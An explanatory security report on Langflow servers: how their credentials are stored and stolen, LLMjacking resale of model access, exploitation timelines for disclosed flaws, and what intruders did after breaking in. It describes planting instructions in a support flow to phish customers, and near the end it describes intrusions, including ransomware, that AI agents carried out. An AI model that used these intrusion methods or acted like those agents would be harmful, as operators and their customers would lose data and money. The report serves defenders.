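Langflow reads many of its settings from environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Operators often keep them in a text file called .env. A sample file from Langflow includes the address of Langflow's own database, with a user name and password. Any code running inside the Langflow process can print all the variables at once. On a typical Langflow server they include database logins, API keys and cloud credentials, according to Sysdig, a cloud security company whose honeypots recorded intruders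 looking for them.

Credentials that users save in the editor become global variables, which any of their flows can use. According to Langflow's *Global variables*, the server encrypts these credentials and by default stores them in a database file, langflow.db. At startup, the server also copies the provider keys it recognises from the environment into the database, once for every existing user. If the shop puts its model key in the .env file for the support flow, the marketing assistant can use that key too. Operators can turn this import off.

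A user can also type a key directly into a component, and the key may then stay in the saved flow. Langflow has a setting that removes such keys from stored flows, and users can leave them out when they export a flow as a file. A user who forgets to leave them out may send a colleague a working key with the flow.

Other secrets are stored in ordinary files. If the operator does not supply a secret key, Langflow generates one and saves it to disk, where the flaw CVE-2026-33497 let strangers read it. Langflow's built-in file components can normally open only files in a storage folder. An operator can remove this limit, but then anyone who can build flows can read the server's secret keys.

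A rented cloud machine may also have access to credentials that aren't stored in any file. The operator gives the machine a role, such as permission to read one storage folder, and a program on the machine requests a temporary credential from the metadata service, an internal address that the cloud provider runs. The operator doesn't have to store a password, but any program on the machine can usually make the same request. Langflow's API Request component blocks requests to the metadata service by default, which stops a user from building a flow that uses it to fetch the credential. This doesn't block requests from Python code that an intruder runs on the server.

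Companies that run Langflow on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, can store each user's global variables in a Kubernetes Secret, a record kept outside Langflow's database. But the server's account must have permission to read, change and delete these records, so an intruder's code running on the server can do the same. The intruder would need each user's ID, because Langflow names the records after the IDs, but a server that manages user accounts has them.

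### What encryption stops

Langflow encrypts saved credentials with Fernet, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. When the shop's developer saves the model key, the server encrypts it with Langflow's secret key and stores the result in the database. When a customer asks about a parcel, the server reads the encrypted key from the database, decrypts it with the same secret key, and sends the model key to the provider with the question.

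The server has to decrypt its stored secrets at any time without a person typing a password, so it must have access to everything decryption requires, and an intruder's code running on the server has that access too. A stronger cipher would not help, because the intruder does not need to break the encryption. A vault that gives the server the secret key on request would not help either.

Encryption at rest, which protects stored data, works against someone who gets the database without the key. This could be a thief who finds a backup in badly protected cloud storage, an employee of the database's hosting company, or an attacker whose exploit can read database tables but not files. Each would see the names of the shop's credentials but not their values.

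A stolen backup can defeat this protection. Langflow tells operators to back up both the database and the configuration folder before certain upgrades. If Langflow generated the secret key itself, that folder contains the key, so anyone who steals the backup can decrypt the credentials. Operators can avoid this by supplying the key from outside that folder and backing it up separately.

EnterpriseDB, a database company whose platform includes Langflow, warns that a single key encrypts the global variables of all users and flows. Users cannot see each other's variables in the editor, but an attacker who gets both the database and the key can decrypt everyone's.

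An attacker can sometimes steal a key without decrypting it. Langflow lets users enter a custom address for a model provider. If a user could enter their own server's address and select the company's key, Langflow would decrypt the key and send it there. For keys that come from the Langflow server's environment, Langflow now requires the operator to approve the custom address before it sends the key.

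### The blast radius of the support flow

An operator works out a server's blast radius, meaning everything an attacker can reach from it, by listing each secret, what it permits, and how long it stays valid.

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop has 200,000 customers in its database and 3,000 open orders. At first it runs one Langflow instance for all departments and gives that instance whatever credentials are at hand. Later it gives the support flow its own instance and credentials with narrow permissions.

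| Stolen secret | What it opens at first | What it opens with narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | Up to $100 of model use an hour | Up to $1 of model use an hour |
| Database login | Names, addresses and orders of 200,000 customers | Delivery dates of 3,000 orders, without names |
| Slack token | Posting in 60 channels | Posting in one channel |
| Langflow API key | Whatever the administrator who created it may do | The flows of an account that owns only the support flow |
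| Administrator's password | Every department's flows | The support flow and its code |
| Langflow's secret key | Every department's saved credentials, with a copy of the database | The support flow's credentials, with a copy of the database |
| The machine's cloud identity | The whole cloud account | One storage folder |

The administrator's password still gives full control of the instance, but that instance now contains much less.

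How long a secret stays valid matters most for the model key. Suppose an intruder breaks in ten days after the shop issued a 90-day key. Three days later the shop removes the intruder, but does not realise that they copied the key. The key works for 80 days from the day of the break-in.

Now suppose that the server uses tokens that expire after one hour. It must be able to request a new token every hour, and so can the intruder's code while it runs there. After the shop removes the intruder, the last token works for at most another hour. The intruder has had access for up to 73 hours, and the most they could have spent is:

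| | Limit of $100 an hour | Limit of $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day key | $192,000 | $1,920 |
| One-hour token | $7,300 | $73 |

The $192,000 figure is a worst case, because the shop would probably see a bill before the 80 days were over. If the intruder had left after a few minutes, a one-hour token would have limited the loss to about $100, even without the lower spending limit. But if nobody had noticed the intruder for months, short-lived tokens would hardly have helped. Replacing the 90-day key on schedule would not have helped either, because the intruder could have read each new key.

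Short-lived tokens do little to protect the customer records. A program can copy 200,000 records in minutes, well before the token expires, so the shop has to limit what the database account can read.

Langflow has started to support short-lived credentials. When a flow runs without the editor, the operator can supply access tokens for its connections, but Langflow rejects refresh tokens and other long-lived secrets supplied this way. Another system must then deliver each new token. An intruder on the server can still read the tokens as they arrive, but cannot steal the long-lived secrets used to obtain more.

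Companies often leave long-lived keys active even after a leak. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Truffle Security, which searches for leaked secrets, found over 9,300 keys to Amazon's cloud (AWS), some of them public since 2022. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of the credentials the researchers tested were still valid. The 768 keys in the title gave full control of an account.

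A credential can also give an attacker more access than the owner would expect from its direct permissions. Sysdig investigated a break-in that began with test credentials left in public AWS storage, next to documents for an AI system. They allowed the attacker to change Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. The attacker added code to one of these functions to gain more privileges, moved through 19 identities in the AWS account, used its paid AI models, and started machines with graphics processors.

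### Theft and resale of model access

LLMjacking means using someone else's paid AI models without permission. According to Sysdig, researchers first documented it in mid-2024, when attackers stole cloud credentials and checked which models those credentials let them use.

The largest published losses appear in Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a report by Google's threat researchers and its incident response business, Mandiant. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report's finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one case in which attackers made more than 500,000 requests to models in under eight hours, or over 17 a second.

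Many of the thieves resell the access through a gateway that Google calls an "LLM Mixer", which uses the stolen keys to run customers' requests. One such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single victim with almost $1 million in charges.

Several victims were billed for AI services they had never used, which attackers had switched on with stolen cloud credentials. A shop that gives its server a cloud identity with wide permissions could receive such a bill even if its chatbot uses a different provider. Cancelling one stolen credential may not stop the charges, because the attacker may have created other accounts. One attacker kept creating and deleting temporary accounts inside the victim's cloud, and checked the billing page to see how much the victim owed.

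These companies had called in investigators, so their losses were probably higher than usual. The attackers often got in with credentials from public GitHub code or with stolen login sessions. Google also warns of flaws in software that routes requests to models, a category that includes LiteLLM. A key stolen from Langflow would be just as useful to a reseller, but these figures do not show how many of the stolen keys came from orchestration servers.

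For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026) placed .env files with fake AWS credentials on a group of honeypots. Over six days, one operator using machines in Google's cloud took 53 of them. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried the credentials on the cheapest model AWS offers, presumably to see whether they worked. The operator's script also looked for the configuration files of AI coding tools.

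Other attackers use a company's models through its server without copying a key. Techzine describes a campaign that the security company Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. One group scanned for AI servers that accept requests from strangers, and others were involved in checking and selling the access. An open endpoint can therefore be worth money to attackers even if its secrets are safe. Pillar's honeypots, which are decoy servers, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many real servers were compromised.

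The buyers may use the access to attack someone else. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found a hacking tool on criminal forums that runs on stolen AI keys. The shop could then pay for attacks on other companies, and the provider's logs would show the shop's key as the source.

### Compared with build servers and password vaults

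Reiter and colleagues call Langflow and similar projects "the exact type of system an attacker would find very valuable" because these projects often have computing power, keys to sensitive data and connections to other important systems. Companies had systems with the same combination of resources and access long before AI agents.

A build server turns developers' code into finished programs and often publishes them. Like Langflow, it runs other people's code by design and needs credentials to work. An intruder there may be able to alter software that thousands of customers install, which would be worse than anything the shop's chatbot could do. A password vault usually holds more secrets than either, since it exists to store them, but it doesn't have to run its users' code, and it can check and record each request for a secret.

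A company that manages data for others can be an even more valuable target than the shop's Langflow server, which gives access to one company's accounts. Capstone Technologies Group's *TruffleHog-Linked Hackers Exploit Trusted AWS Access to Breach Cloud Environments* describes attackers who stole credentials from Qubole, a data-processing service. Qubole's customers had given it access to their AWS accounts, so the attackers could enter those accounts, collect more secrets and download stored files.

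Langflow servers therefore stand out more for holding valuable secrets with little protection than for the number of secrets they hold. For example, a team may put a trial server on the internet and forget about it.

Selling a victim's computing power is also an old practice. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes attackers who used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency on customers' accounts in November 2025. Stealing model access is newer. It can run up a bill much faster than mining, and the thief doesn't have to install a mining program. Google expects criminals to come to prefer it to mining.

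Auth0, which sells login software, argues that a stolen model key can be more dangerous than a stolen cloud key because it may expose internal prompts and private data. That risk depends on what the key's owner keeps in the account behind it. A thief with a basic key can send prompts to the model at the owner's expense, but may not be able to read the prompts the owner has sent.

The orchestration server is a better place to find that material. It holds each agent's instructions and the chat logs, and it can search whatever documents the flows use. Langflow warns that if the operator sends records of each run to an outside monitoring service, all users' inputs and outputs go to the same project. An attacker who also stole the key to that service could then read every department's conversations, including the personnel department's questions about sick leave.

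An intruder who can edit flows can also change how an agent behaves. In the shop's support flow, they could add a sentence telling the model to send customers to a fake refund page that asks for their card details. Customers would have little reason to be suspicious, because the chat would still be on the shop's real website. An attacker on a build server can do comparable harm but has to write working code and get it into a release, whereas the added instruction is plain text and can take effect in the next conversation. Replacing all the stolen keys would not remove the instruction, so the shop would also have to compare the flow with a copy from before the break-in.

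## How soon and how long known flaws are attacked

When someone publishes the details of a flaw, attackers can read them as soon as operators can. The patch window is the time from that disclosure until a given server runs repaired software. It might last two days on the online shop's server, while a forgotten trial server might never be patched.

A researcher usually reports a flaw privately, and the developers write a fix. If they release it before anyone publishes the details, operators who update promptly are safe by the time most attackers learn of the flaw. If the details come out first, operators have no fix to install. Once the details are public, attackers build an exploit while operators arrange the upgrade, and a server is in danger if the attackers finish first.

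According to GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, Langflow released a fix for CVE-2025-3248, the flaw in its code checker, on March 31, 2025, 37 days after Horizon3 reported it and a week before the public CVE record appeared on April 7. VulnCheck added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on April 12. Operators who installed the new version within a week and a half did so before the first recorded attacks.

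### Twenty hours after an advisory

The advisory for CVE-2026-33017, a flaw that let strangers run their own code through a public flow, appeared on GitHub on March 17, 2026, at 20:05 UTC. Within hours, Sysdig set up vulnerable copies of Langflow with several cloud providers in different regions and recorded the attacks on them. The first attempt came at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after the advisory.

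Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from six IP addresses, probably used by fewer than six attackers. Four sent the same code, most of them within minutes of each other, and Sysdig thinks one operator was behind them. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, which suggests a second operator.

GitHub had no public exploit code for the flaw when the attacks began. Whoever used the four matching addresses seems to have run Nuclei, a free scanner that checks servers using test templates. Nuclei's official collection had no template for this flaw, so someone had probably written a private one within a day.

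These first requests only checked which account each server was running under, which a security researcher might also do. When SC Media asked Sysdig about this for its article *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours*, Michael Clark, Sysdig's head of threat research, answered that researchers do not normally download further programs onto a server, but these intruders did. His argument applies more to the second group, which arrived about an hour later, than to the first scans. Even if the first scans are excluded, the second group took secrets from a decoy just under 25 hours after the advisory.

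The first attack anywhere may have come in less than 20 hours, because Sysdig could not see attacks on other people's servers or any before its decoys were running.

### Twenty hours against twenty days

Sysdig compares its result with the median time organisations take to install a patch, which it puts at about 20 days. If attacks start after 20 hours, attackers have about 19 days before half of the organisations have updated. A monthly update schedule is therefore too slow for a server exposed to the internet.

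Twenty hours is the time until the first attempt on any of Sysdig's decoys, and the first attempt on a particular server might come much later. The comparison therefore does not show that attackers reached half of all Langflow servers in those 19 days. One of VulnCheck's canaries gives a rough idea of how long a single server might go before a break-in. Reiter and colleagues started it on May 12, 2026, with an old version of Langflow and auto-login on, and an intruder had an interactive session on it less than eight days later. That is well under 20 days, though it is only one server.

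The 20-day figure is less well supported than the 20-hour one, because Sysdig names no source for it and does not say which organisations or programs it covers. A company may update its main systems in 20 days but never update a Langflow server it set up as a trial.

The subtraction also assumes that operators could install a patch on the first day, but they could have done so only by running unfinished software. BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* told readers to install a development build, 1.9.0.dev8. The finished version, 1.9.0, came out on April 14, according to CrowdSec, 28 days after the advisory. An operator who waited for that release and then took the median 20 days to install it would have patched on May 4, 48 days after the advisory.

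Sysdig argues that this case is part of a wider trend. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 CVEs and found that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. Attackers have probably become faster, but such figures exaggerate the change. The median can include only flaws that attackers have already exploited, and they have had less time to exploit recent ones. CVE-2024-37014, a Langflow flaw with a 2024 number, joined VulnCheck's list only in August 2026. A count made that spring would have left it out, and adding such late cases raises the median for 2024.

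### Old flaws that still work

Attackers were still using CVE-2025-3248 long after it was fixed. On April 22, 2026, 387 days after Langflow released the fix, an intruder used the flaw to break into one of VulnCheck's decoys. According to GCVE, Shadowserver's honeypots usually recorded one or two connections a day that tried the flaw, but recorded 32 on July 22. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, counted 3,968 attempts in one week of September. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a collection of social media posts about the flaw, includes that count and reports from November of another attack on a VulnCheck decoy. Microsoft had linked the IP address behind that attack to an AI agent hunting for leaked secrets.

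Trying an old flaw takes an attacker almost no effort. GreyNoise found these attempts within "ordinary commodity crawling", in which a program tries many known flaws on one address after another. An attacker has reason to keep a flaw in such a program as long as it occasionally works. Old flaws have also worked outside the decoys. ManageEngine's *JADEPUFFER* describes a ransomware operation, first documented on July 1, 2026, that got in through one.

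CVE-2026-0768 shows that a flaw can also be public for months before anyone is known to use it. It is another record of the code checker running code that strangers send. Researchers at Trend Micro reported it through the Zero Day Initiative in July 2025, and Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) made it public on January 9. GCVE (2026) dates the first recorded attack to August 29, 232 days later. An operator who had seen no attacks by the summer might reasonably have stopped worrying about the flaw.

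August 29 may be when VulnCheck first saw a particular kind of request rather than when attackers first exploited the weakness. Attackers had been sending code to the same checker since April 2025, in attacks tracked under the older CVE number.

The interval between disclosure and the first recorded attack has varied widely:

| Flaw | Disclosed | First recorded attack | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
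| CVE-2026-33017 | March 17, 2026 | March 18, 2026 | 20 hours |
| CVE-2025-3248 | April 7, 2025 | By April 12, 2025 | 5 days |
| CVE-2026-0770 | January 9, 2026 | By February 14, 2026 | 36 days |
| CVE-2026-5027 | March 27, 2026 | May 20, 2026 | 54 days |
| CVE-2026-0769 | January 9, 2026 | June 23, 2026 | 165 days |
| CVE-2026-0768 | January 9, 2026 | August 29, 2026 | 232 days |

The two dates marked "by" are when VulnCheck listed the flaws as exploited, so the attacks may have started earlier. VulnCheck's records show such a delay for CVE-2026-5027, the flaw in Langflow's file upload. The intruder who used it had a session on a canary on May 20, but VulnCheck listed the flaw on June 8, 19 days later.

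The date of the first recorded attack also depends on when someone starts looking. CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* dates the first attacks on that flaw to January 23, 2026, around the time CrowdSec began checking for them. The intervals in the table are therefore upper limits, because attacks may have started earlier.

### From the first attack to an official warning

Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of one Langflow flaw that attackers had used. It had added eleven more by mid-August and added CVE-2026-0768 at the end of that month. Ferris (2026), in *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow*, points to another, CVE-2026-105740, with 1,423 recorded attempts to exploit it between September 19 and mid-October, bringing the total to at least fourteen. Version 1.9.0 had fixed that flaw five months before the attempts began.

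CISA's catalog has grown more slowly. It contained only six Langflow flaws on October 30, according to The Hacker News, and the newest dated from August 4. The delay between VulnCheck's list and CISA's has varied widely. CISA added CVE-2026-9198 on the same day as VulnCheck and CVE-2026-33017 six days after VulnCheck did. It took 118 days to add CVE-2025-34291, the login theft through the browser, and 157 days for CVE-2026-0770.

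Other governments' warnings can come even later. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026) drew attention to CVE-2026-55255 on July 8, the day after CISA listed it and 12 days after VulnCheck did. An operator who waits for official warnings may act months after attacks begin.

When CISA adds a flaw to the catalog, US federal civilian agencies must deal with it by a deadline. CISA gave them three weeks for CVE-2025-3248, until May 26, 2025. It gave them two weeks for CVE-2025-34291, until June 4, 2026, according to thrunt's *Langflow Origin Validation Error Vulnerability*, a copy of the catalog entry.

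CISA's deadline for agencies to address CVE-2026-33017 was April 8, according to Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*. Version 1.9.0 came out six days later, so agencies could not meet the deadline by installing a finished release. They could still comply by applying other protections or no longer using the product, both of which the order allowed.

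On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced its uniform approach with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Under the directive, how urgently agencies must fix a flaw depends on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Tenable says agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must look for signs that someone has already broken in. CISA rates CVE-2025-3248 as automatable and as giving total control, so the three-day deadline would probably apply to an exposed federal server with that flaw.

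Three days is more than three times as long as the first attackers took to attack CVE-2026-33017. The search for earlier break-ins may therefore matter as much as the shorter deadline, because a patch does not remove an intruder. The shop doesn't have to follow the directive, but it could use the same criteria to decide which updates can't wait until Monday.

### When the exploit comes ready-made

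Metasploit, the attack-testing toolkit, lets people exploit flaws they know little about. Ferris reports that its maintainer, Rapid7, added six Langflow modules in October 2026, five of them for critical flaws that let an attacker run code. Three of those five flaws are CVE-2026-0768, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-10134, the last of which has the maximum severity score of 10 and can be exploited without a login. The other two, CVE-2026-7873 and CVE-2026-93674, require an account.

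Rapid7 had already announced Langflow exploits in its *Metasploit Wrap Up* (2026) in mid-August, and again in the August 28 edition.

Ferris argues that the October modules change the practical danger because anyone with a standard toolkit can now use the flaws. This is true for unskilled attackers, but skilled attackers were already using them. VulnCheck's *New exploits for FOSSBilling, Apache Solr, Langflow, Pyquokka FlightServer, ThemeFusion Avada Builder* (2026) reported the first known use of CVE-2026-0769 in June, four months before the October release. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck knew of no public exploit for CVE-2026-0768 when attacks on it began, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*. Waiting for public exploit code before acting would have left operators exposed to attacks on both flaws and on CVE-2026-33017.

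### What decoy counts say about real victims

VulnCheck recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts on its Langflow canaries through three flaws, CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. "Successful" means only that the exploit worked on a canary. The total cannot be a count of victims, because it is more than twice the highest published estimate of exposed Langflow servers, which is 7,000.

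A few attackers can make many attempts. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reports over 360 attempts to use CVE-2026-0768 on VulnCheck's canaries in the UK within days. According to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026), the attempts came from about 20 addresses, or about 18 per address. If a few of those addresses belonged to one operator, as in Sysdig's study, there were fewer than 20 attackers.

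The count also rises with the number of decoys, so a company that doubled its decoys could record twice as many attacks even if attackers' behavior stayed the same. For the same reason, GreyNoise's weekly figures and VulnCheck's total are not comparable.

Decoy counts are better evidence about the danger to a given server. The attackers had no special reason to choose VulnCheck's canaries, which hold no real company's data, so they most likely found them by scanning. The same scans would find a real server with the same version and settings. If the shop ran such a server, it should expect an attack within days or weeks. Its risk would be lower if auto-login were off, since the canary that was compromised in eight days had it on.

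Nobody has published a count of compromised servers, and estimating one would require both the rate of attacks and the number of real servers vulnerable to them. VulnCheck reports hundreds of vulnerable hosts still online in August 2026. If attackers scan widely enough to find the canaries repeatedly, they have probably tried many of those hosts too, so hundreds of compromised servers would be plausible.

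### Reports that waited for a fix

Langflow's developers handled Horizon3's report in 37 days, but other researchers waited longer. The Zero Day Initiative sent its report on CVE-2026-0769 to Langflow's GitHub account on July 18, 2025. It asked for an update on September 11 and for the fix on October 10, then warned on December 10 that it would publish. Its chronology lists no reply. The Zero Day Initiative published its advisory without a patch on January 9, 2026, 175 days after the report. A companion advisory from the Zero Day Initiative (2026), about components that contain a Python function, has the same dates.

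Tenable tried three times in January and February 2026 to reach the maintainers about the file upload flaw, CVE-2026-5027. It published details of the flaw on March 27, and version 1.9.0 was released 18 days later.

Operators remained at risk while the reports went unanswered. The reports may have gone to the wrong people. Langflow changed owners during 2025, and a message to a project's GitHub account does not necessarily reach the staff who handle security.

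SC Media reports that Langflow assigned the severity score for CVE-2026-33017, so its developers evidently knew about the advisory. The details still came out four weeks before a finished release.

More recently, the order of fix and disclosure has improved. Vulnerability reports now go to IBM, according to The Hacker News. Version 1.13.0 came out six days before IBM disclosed the two critical flaws that the release fixed. Operators who updated in those six days were protected before the announcement, though they had no particular reason to hurry.

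### Which releases fixed the two disputed flaws

Langflow fixed CVE-2026-5027 in version 1.9.0 in April, about three months after Tenable first contacted it in January. Tenable, which found the flaw, advises operators to install 1.9.0 or later, and Orca Security likewise lists versions up to 1.8.4 as affected. Other accounts date the fix later. Daily Security Review reports that it came in version 1.10.0, on the day in June when VulnCheck confirmed attacks, and The Stack puts the delay between Tenable's report and the fix at six months.

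The operators attacked in May could have prevented the attacks by updating, because a repaired version had been available for five weeks when the intruder entered VulnCheck's canary. They would have had no update to install if 1.10.0 had been the first repaired version.

Version 1.8.2 was still vulnerable to CVE-2026-33017, though operators have had conflicting information about this. thrunt's *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability* reproduces the US government's description of the flaw, which covers every version before 1.9.0. SC Media and BeyondMachines also place the fix in 1.9.0. Attackers were already using the flaw, so operators who stopped at 1.8.2 remained exposed to attack.

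Version 1.9.0 was also vulnerable. According to Ferris, CVE-2026-10134 lets a stranger run code through the same public endpoint in versions up to 1.9.3.

Holm Security found no source identifying the version that fixed CVE-2026-0768. The Zero Day Initiative confirmed the flaw in releases up to 1.4.2, but 1.4.3 may also be vulnerable. The flaw is in the code checker. Since version 1.10.1, the checker no longer executes the definitions it checks, so that release probably fixed the flaw.

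### Do detailed advisories help attackers more than defenders?

Sysdig's study is the best evidence that attackers build exploits from published advisories. The advisory for CVE-2026-33017 named the vulnerable endpoint and explained how an attacker could get code into a flow. Sysdig concluded that this was enough to build an exploit. With a vaguer advisory, attackers would have had to find the endpoint themselves.

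That might not have taken them long, because Langflow is open source and anyone can compare the code before and after a fix. In August 2026, the security researcher known as BRuteLogic recommended the related method of looking for other routes to the same dangerous function, much as Srivastava had done. An attacker with this skill could have worked from the development build, so a vague advisory would have delayed mainly less skilled attackers.

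Defenders needed the details too, because for four weeks they had no finished release to install. Sysdig told operators without a patch to restrict access to the vulnerable endpoint or turn off public flows. They could block that endpoint only because the advisory named it. With a vaguer advisory, the shop would have had to take its whole chatbot offline or hope that attackers didn't know which endpoint was vulnerable either.

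The timing of other attacks doesn't show a clear effect of how detailed a disclosure is. The Zero Day Initiative disclosed CVE-2026-0768 and CVE-2026-0770 on the same day, in short advisories that contained no exploit. Attackers took 232 days to use the first but were using the second within 36 days.

Attackers seem to have been slower to exploit CVE-2026-33497, which exposed Langflow's signing key. According to CrowdSec, its advisory included a complete one-line example of the attack, and Nuclei had a public template by July 13, 2026. Yet VulnCheck did not list the flaw as exploited until August 11, and CrowdSec first saw an attempt on August 19. CrowdSec had been looking only since August 3, so it could have missed earlier attempts, but nobody reported a rush like the one in March. Attackers may have preferred CVE-2026-33017 because it let them run code with a single request, whereas a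 stolen signing key requires further steps.

Six or seven flaws are too few to separate the effect of an advisory's wording from everything else that attracts attackers to a flaw. The advisory's details probably saved the first attackers some hours or days in March. Operators had to wait four weeks for version 1.9.0, so publishing the same advisory after that release would have protected them better than publishing a vaguer one before it.

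The order makes no difference to owners who never update. A server still running a version of Langflow from early 2025 is vulnerable to an exploit that has been public for more than a year and a half. The attempts recorded this autumn targeted such servers.

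## What intruders did after breaking in

Intruders have used orchestration servers to build botnets, mine cryptocurrency, collect credentials and attack other companies' databases. Since the summer of 2026, researchers have also described intrusions in which an AI agent carried out much of the attack.

Many of the most detailed accounts come from decoys, but some of the victims were real:

| Case | Main aim | Whose machines |
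|---|---|---|
| The Flodrix botnet, 2025 | Flood other websites with traffic | Not stated |
| VulnCheck's first intruder, May and June 2026 | Collect credentials and keep access | A decoy |
| VulnCheck's second intruder, April to June 2026 | Mine cryptocurrency | A decoy, then another machine whose owner is unknown |
| Database extortion, published in July 2026 | Demand a ransom | The Langflow server was probably a decoy, the database server belonged to a real victim |
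| Deletions in Microsoft's cloud, June 2026 | Destroy stored data and services | A real customer |
| AI-assisted searches for leaked secrets, from October 2026 | Steal data from cloud accounts | Real customers, and one Langflow decoy |

These Langflow cases are better evidence of what intruders want than of what companies have lost. Microsoft reconstructed break-ins at LiteLLM, Kestra and RAGFlow servers that were not decoys, and those intruders also went after keys and processing power.

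### Flodrix: servers for flooding other websites

Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* describes how attackers tried in 2025 to add Langflow servers to a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that one operator controls remotely. They broke in through the flaw in Langflow's code checker, using an exploit that someone else had published on GitHub. Trend Micro thinks they had first collected a list of exposed servers, possibly from a search engine for internet-connected machines.

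Before installing anything, the attackers checked which account Langflow ran under, printed its environment variables, tried to read the root user's command history, and examined the network settings. They sent the results to their own server, although they seem to have been mainly interested in the machine itself.

A script then downloaded versions of the Flodrix malware for different types of processor and tried each one until one ran. Flodrix connects to its operator's server and waits for commands to flood a target with traffic, which can make a website unavailable. Each command specifies the target, method and duration of the attack. The malware also stops certain other programs on the machine, reports which ones, and deletes its own file to make an investigation harder.

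In the attack Trend Micro studied, Flodrix contacted its operator, then shut down and deleted itself because the script had started it with an invalid argument. Trend Micro concludes that the attackers were testing which version worked on which machine and picking out valuable servers for later. The invalid argument could also have been a mistake in an unfinished script. Trend Micro found several versions of the script on the attackers' server and took them as a sign that the attackers were still developing it.

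Either way, an owner who inspected the server a week later might have found no malware, but the attackers would still have had the contents of its environment variables.

### The miner that came back

An intruder broke into one of VulnCheck's decoy servers on April 22, 2026, through the same flaw the Flodrix attackers used, and left only a small file to mark the machine. Reiter and colleagues date the next activity to May 19, when the intruder installed a program to route internet traffic through the server. A second such program followed on May 25, and cryptocurrency mining began on May 29, 37 days after the first break-in.

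On June 10, the intruder switched off the Linux service that records security-related activity on the machine. An investigator relying on that service's records would know little about what the intruder did afterward, a gap VulnCheck calls a "forensic blind spot".

On June 23, the intruder used another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0769, to install a further program. Fifteen minutes later there was a copy in the container's storage volume, so the program would have remained if an operator had replaced the container but kept the volume. A minute after the copy appeared, the intruder added a script whose name suggests that it restarts the program if it stops.

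The next day the intruder used the decoy server to scan for other targets, and on June 25 used it to log in to another machine. Reiter and colleagues do not say who owned that machine, so it may have belonged to a real victim rather than to the intruder.

Reiter and colleagues attribute all of this activity to one attacker but don't explain how they connected the break-in in April with the visits in May. A decoy that anyone can enter may receive several intruders over two months, and almost four weeks passed between the first two visits. The later steps are easier to see as one operation because they follow each other closely and serve the same purpose.

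### Credentials and lasting access

The intruder on VulnCheck's other decoy mainly wanted credentials. This server ran Langflow 1.6.9 with auto-login on, and the intruder got in on May 20 through the file-upload flaw, CVE-2026-5027. Over the next nine days they installed a program for collecting credentials, several for relaying traffic, and SimpleHelp, a commercial product that support staff use to control computers remotely. A company that already uses SimpleHelp might not notice another copy.

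On May 29 the intruder scheduled a script to run every hour. The credential collector ran for about 20 seconds the following evening and sent its results to an outside server. When VulnCheck's staff investigated on June 8, the machine was connected to a chat server that let the intruder send it commands.

The recorded theft came ten days after the break-in. On a real server, an owner who noticed the intruder in the first week might have prevented the theft, although someone with control of the machine could have read its secrets at any time. By May 30 the intruder had several ways to return, so fixing the original flaw would no longer have kept them out.

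Other intruders did not wait. In Sysdig's study of March 2026, attackers took secrets from a decoy within hours of the first attack.

After a quick theft, the owner mainly needs to cancel credentials. If the intruder stayed for several weeks, the owner has to remove every program the intruder left before issuing new credentials.

### MuddyWater and the browser flaw

MuddyWater, a hacking group tied to Iran's intelligence ministry, has reportedly used CVE-2025-34291, the flaw that let a malicious web page steal a Langflow user's login. The evidence that the flaw was exploited is stronger than the evidence that MuddyWater was responsible. Reiter and colleagues list the flaw as exploited from January 2026 but name no group. Its entry in CISA's catalog also confirms that attacks took place but doesn't attribute them to anyone.

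The method is not enough to identify the group. The flaw would suit spies, because an attacker who prepares for each target can use it to reach a server on an internal network, but criminals can prepare just as carefully.

An operator doesn't need to know who the attacker is to decide whether to update, since the repair is the same for any attacker. The attacker's identity matters more after a break-in. A criminal would probably sell the shop's model key, whereas an intelligence service might ignore the key and read the chat logs for months. An intruder may therefore have taken data even if the operator finds no mining program and no unusual bill.

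### JADEPUFFER: from a Langflow server to someone else's database

On July 1, 2026, Sysdig described an attack that it considers the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a language model. The attacker, which Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, began on a Langflow server and ended by destroying data on a separate database server.

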